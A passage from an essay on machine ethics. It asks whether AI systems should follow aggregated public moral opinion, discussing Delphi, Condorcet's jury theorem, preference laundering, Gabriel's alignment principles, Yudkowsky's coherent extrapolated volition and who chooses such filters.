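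On new examples, Delphi's answers agreed with people's judgments 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, which had no special training in ethics, scored 60.2% when the prompt contained no examples and 82.8% when it contained 30. Delphi also made some terrible mistakes, such as labeling genocide acceptable "if it creates jobs".

A perfect match with public opinion would remove errors like that one, assuming the public condemns genocide for jobs. It wouldn't answer the objection in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) that a system answering "it's wrong" is telling people how to behave, even if its developers only meant to describe what people think.

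Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgments and call the result "populism without democracy". They discuss a contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight came very close to the truth. They call the comparison a category error because moral judgments can't be checked the way a scale can check an ox's weight. Majorities in parts of Europe hold hostile views of Roma people, for example, and a model that learned those views accurately would repeat an injustice. Societies have corrected such views through argument and dissent, which a fixed average leaves out.

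In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that describing moral beliefs doesn't mean endorsing them. The World Values Survey has reported people's moral views since 1981, and nobody takes its reports as advice to adopt those views. Jiang and colleagues agree that the claim that people should follow the most common view needs further arguments. They offer none, and they reject the use of Delphi as a moral authority.

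Talat and colleagues had argued that conflicting judgments can't be combined into one coherent ethical system. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophers usually start from conflicting intuitions and revise both the intuitions and the principles until they fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. This is a good reply, but the method allows philosophers to reject a popular intuition. Jiang and colleagues did something similar when they tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which, they note, excludes the opinions of people who support slavery.

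The comparison with the World Values Survey works only if the system's output makes clear whose opinion it is. "Most Americans in this sample think it's wrong" is a description, but "it's wrong" is a verdict. An assistant that follows the distribution goes further, because it acts on the verdict. The argument for letting it do so has a step that no survey can supply:

1. Most people think that X is wrong.
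2. An AI system should avoid whatever most people think is wrong.
3. Therefore, an AI system should avoid X.

A perfect match with public opinion would establish only the first line. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) makes the general point that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because they could be mistaken. Santurkar and colleagues, who built the OpinionQA test, also warned against treating a match with human opinion as a target.

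The second line is still reasonable for some questions. Many of Delphi's examples concern manners, such as whether it's rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. or greet someone with a kiss on the cheek. If nearly everyone in a country finds a greeting rude, then it more or less is rude there, and an assistant helping a traveller should go by local opinion. Gabriel adds that shared moral beliefs help communities cooperate, so it may be prudent for AI systems to respect them even if nobody can prove them true. These are reasons to consider common opinion, but they wouldn't make a majority right to approve of slavery.

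### Are common views evidence of right ones?

Someone could defend the second line by arguing that many people are less likely to be wrong than one person. Jiang and colleagues mention this possibility without endorsing it. They compare moral judgments to guesses about the number of marbles in a jar, which can be far off individually but close on average.

The best-known mathematical version is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is right, and each voter has the same chance of choosing the right one. If that chance is above one half and the voters judge independently, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches 100%.

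If 1,001 independent voters are each right 52% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if those voters take their views from 25 independent sources, each with about the same number of followers and each right 52% of the time, there are only 25 independent judgments. The majority is then right only about 58% of the time.

| Where 1,001 opinions come from | Chance that the majority is right |
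|---|---|
| 1,001 independent people, each right 52% of the time | 90% |
| 25 independent sources, each right 52% of the time | 58% |
| One source behind more than half of the opinions, right 52% of the time | 52% |
| 1,001 independent people, each right 48% of the time | 10% |

Web text often resembles the middle rows. Newspapers reprint agency reports, bloggers repeat columnists, and people post slogans they got from someone else. Deduplication misses reworded copies, and drawing more answers from a model adds no independent judgments.

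Even a perfect distribution wouldn't show how many independent judgments lie behind it, which affects how strongly it supports the more popular answer. Suppose two answers seem equally likely to be right before we learn that opinion splits 60 to 40 between them. If the split comes from 25 independent sources, 15 against 10, and each is right 52% of the time, the odds in favour of the more popular answer are about 3 to 2. If the same split comes from 1,000 such sources, 600 against 400, the odds are about nine million to one.

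This problem affects real publics too, since people get many of their views from parents, churches and the same few news programmes. But complete dependence is an extreme assumption, because people reject some of what they read. If they are more likely to repeat good arguments than bad ones, an opinion's spread is some evidence in its favour. For many questions, the true figure is probably between those in the first two rows.

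The last row of the table is more worrying, because if people are right slightly less than half of the time, adding more of them makes the majority almost certain to be wrong. This can happen when a whole society shares a prejudice. John Stuart Mill observed that a belief everyone holds in one age can seem a "palpable" absurdity in a later one. To know whether people are right more than half of the time on a moral question, you'd need some other way of finding the right answer. And if the question has no right answer, as some philosophers believe of all moral questions, the theorem doesn't apply.

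### Alternatives to raw opinion

If an AI system shouldn't follow public opinion as it stands, developers could have it follow a corrected version. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, discusses "laundering" preferences, which means leaving some out before adding up the rest. Gabriel describes several kinds of preferences that might be suspect. People can want things that harm them, want to see others suffer, or want to control other people's private lives. People who have been poor all their lives may also ask for too little because they have learned not to expect more.

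*Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* summarises a similar argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that a democracy needn't satisfy every preference people have, partly because some result from unjust conditions.

Filtering can reverse a result. Suppose that 45 of 100 people want to practise their religion in public and the other 55 want to ban this. If every preference counts, the ban wins 55 to 45. If the filter removes preferences about how other people live, the ban loses 45 to 0.

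But a filter that broad would also remove some generous preferences. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses both altruistic and antisocial preferences in its treatment of laundering. If some of the majority had supported the minority's freedom out of sympathy, the filter would remove that support too, because it concerns other people's lives. Removing only malicious preferences would avoid this, but someone would have to judge people's motives, which a distribution of answers doesn't record.

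Gabriel looks instead for principles that people can accept even though they disagree about morality. He thinks this is a better aim than finding the true moral theory, because even someone who found it couldn't persuade everybody else, and building it into AI would mean imposing it on them. He considers three ways to find such principles:

- **Overlapping consensus:** people with different beliefs support the same principle for their own reasons. Human rights are his main example, since people from many religious and philosophical traditions defend them.
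- **Veil of ignorance:** people choose principles without knowing who they are, as in Rawls' thought experiment. Gabriel suggests that they might insist on safety and human control, and perhaps on benefits for the worst-off.
- **Social choice:** people's views are combined fairly, or people vote on principles after public discussion.

Accurate opinion data could help with the first of these by showing whether a principle has support in every group or only a majority overall. But people who support the same principle may interpret it differently. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that the guidelines converged on principles such as fairness and privacy but differed substantially on how to interpret them. Rights against violence have wide support but leave many questions open. Rights to goods such as health care would give AI systems more guidance but have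 less support.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) departs furthest from what people currently say. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A perfect opinion model would predict that Fred will ask for box A. Yudkowsky argues that Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky's proposal for a superintelligent AI extends this to everyone. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, could think faster, had become who they wish to be and had developed further together. It would act only where these wishes agree. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could block a weak, confused wish held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. Preventing something should also take less agreement than making it happen.

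The proposal deals with ignorance and prejudice better than raw opinion does, but it would be very hard to check because nobody can interview the people humanity might become. A deliberative poll is a small extrapolation of the same kind, but its participants report their own views after learning more and talking to each other. Yudkowsky warns that a person shouldn't claim to act on a friend's behalf once the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, although he would let an AI extrapolate further than that.

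### Who chooses the filter?

The democratic objection to all these alternatives is that somebody has to decide how to correct people's opinions. A preference that one person considers malicious can be another's sincere moral belief. Someone must also decide which disagreements are reasonable, and what it means for a person to have become who they wished to be. Yudkowsky admits that programmers would choose the starting point, and writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He considers asking a trusted person to approve or reject the predicted outcome, but someone would have to choose that person too.

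Even if an AI followed raw opinion, someone would still have to choose the questions and their wording, the population, and whether to ask people before or after they have discussed the issue. The timing alone would have changed the answer in the Dallas experiment, where a majority of Republicans favored admitting fewer refugees before the discussion and only a minority did afterward.

A democratic answer is to let the public choose the filter through a procedure that people can take part in and later challenge. Gabriel argues that voting and public discussion can make principles legitimate as well as justified, because people have actually endorsed them. A model's forecast that people would endorse a principle couldn't give it that legitimacy.

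The majority might choose a bad filter, or one that protects the majority's prejudices. People could vote on a rule to prevent this, but then they would need a rule for that vote, and so on. Gabriel acknowledges this regress. Countries stop it somewhere, often with a constitution that an ordinary majority can't change but a larger one can. He describes a similar proposal for AI, in which people could delegate lower-level rules but would have to give stronger approval to a system's fundamental goals. Such a constitution could still contain mistakes, so people, including those whose views are rare today, would need a way to correct them.
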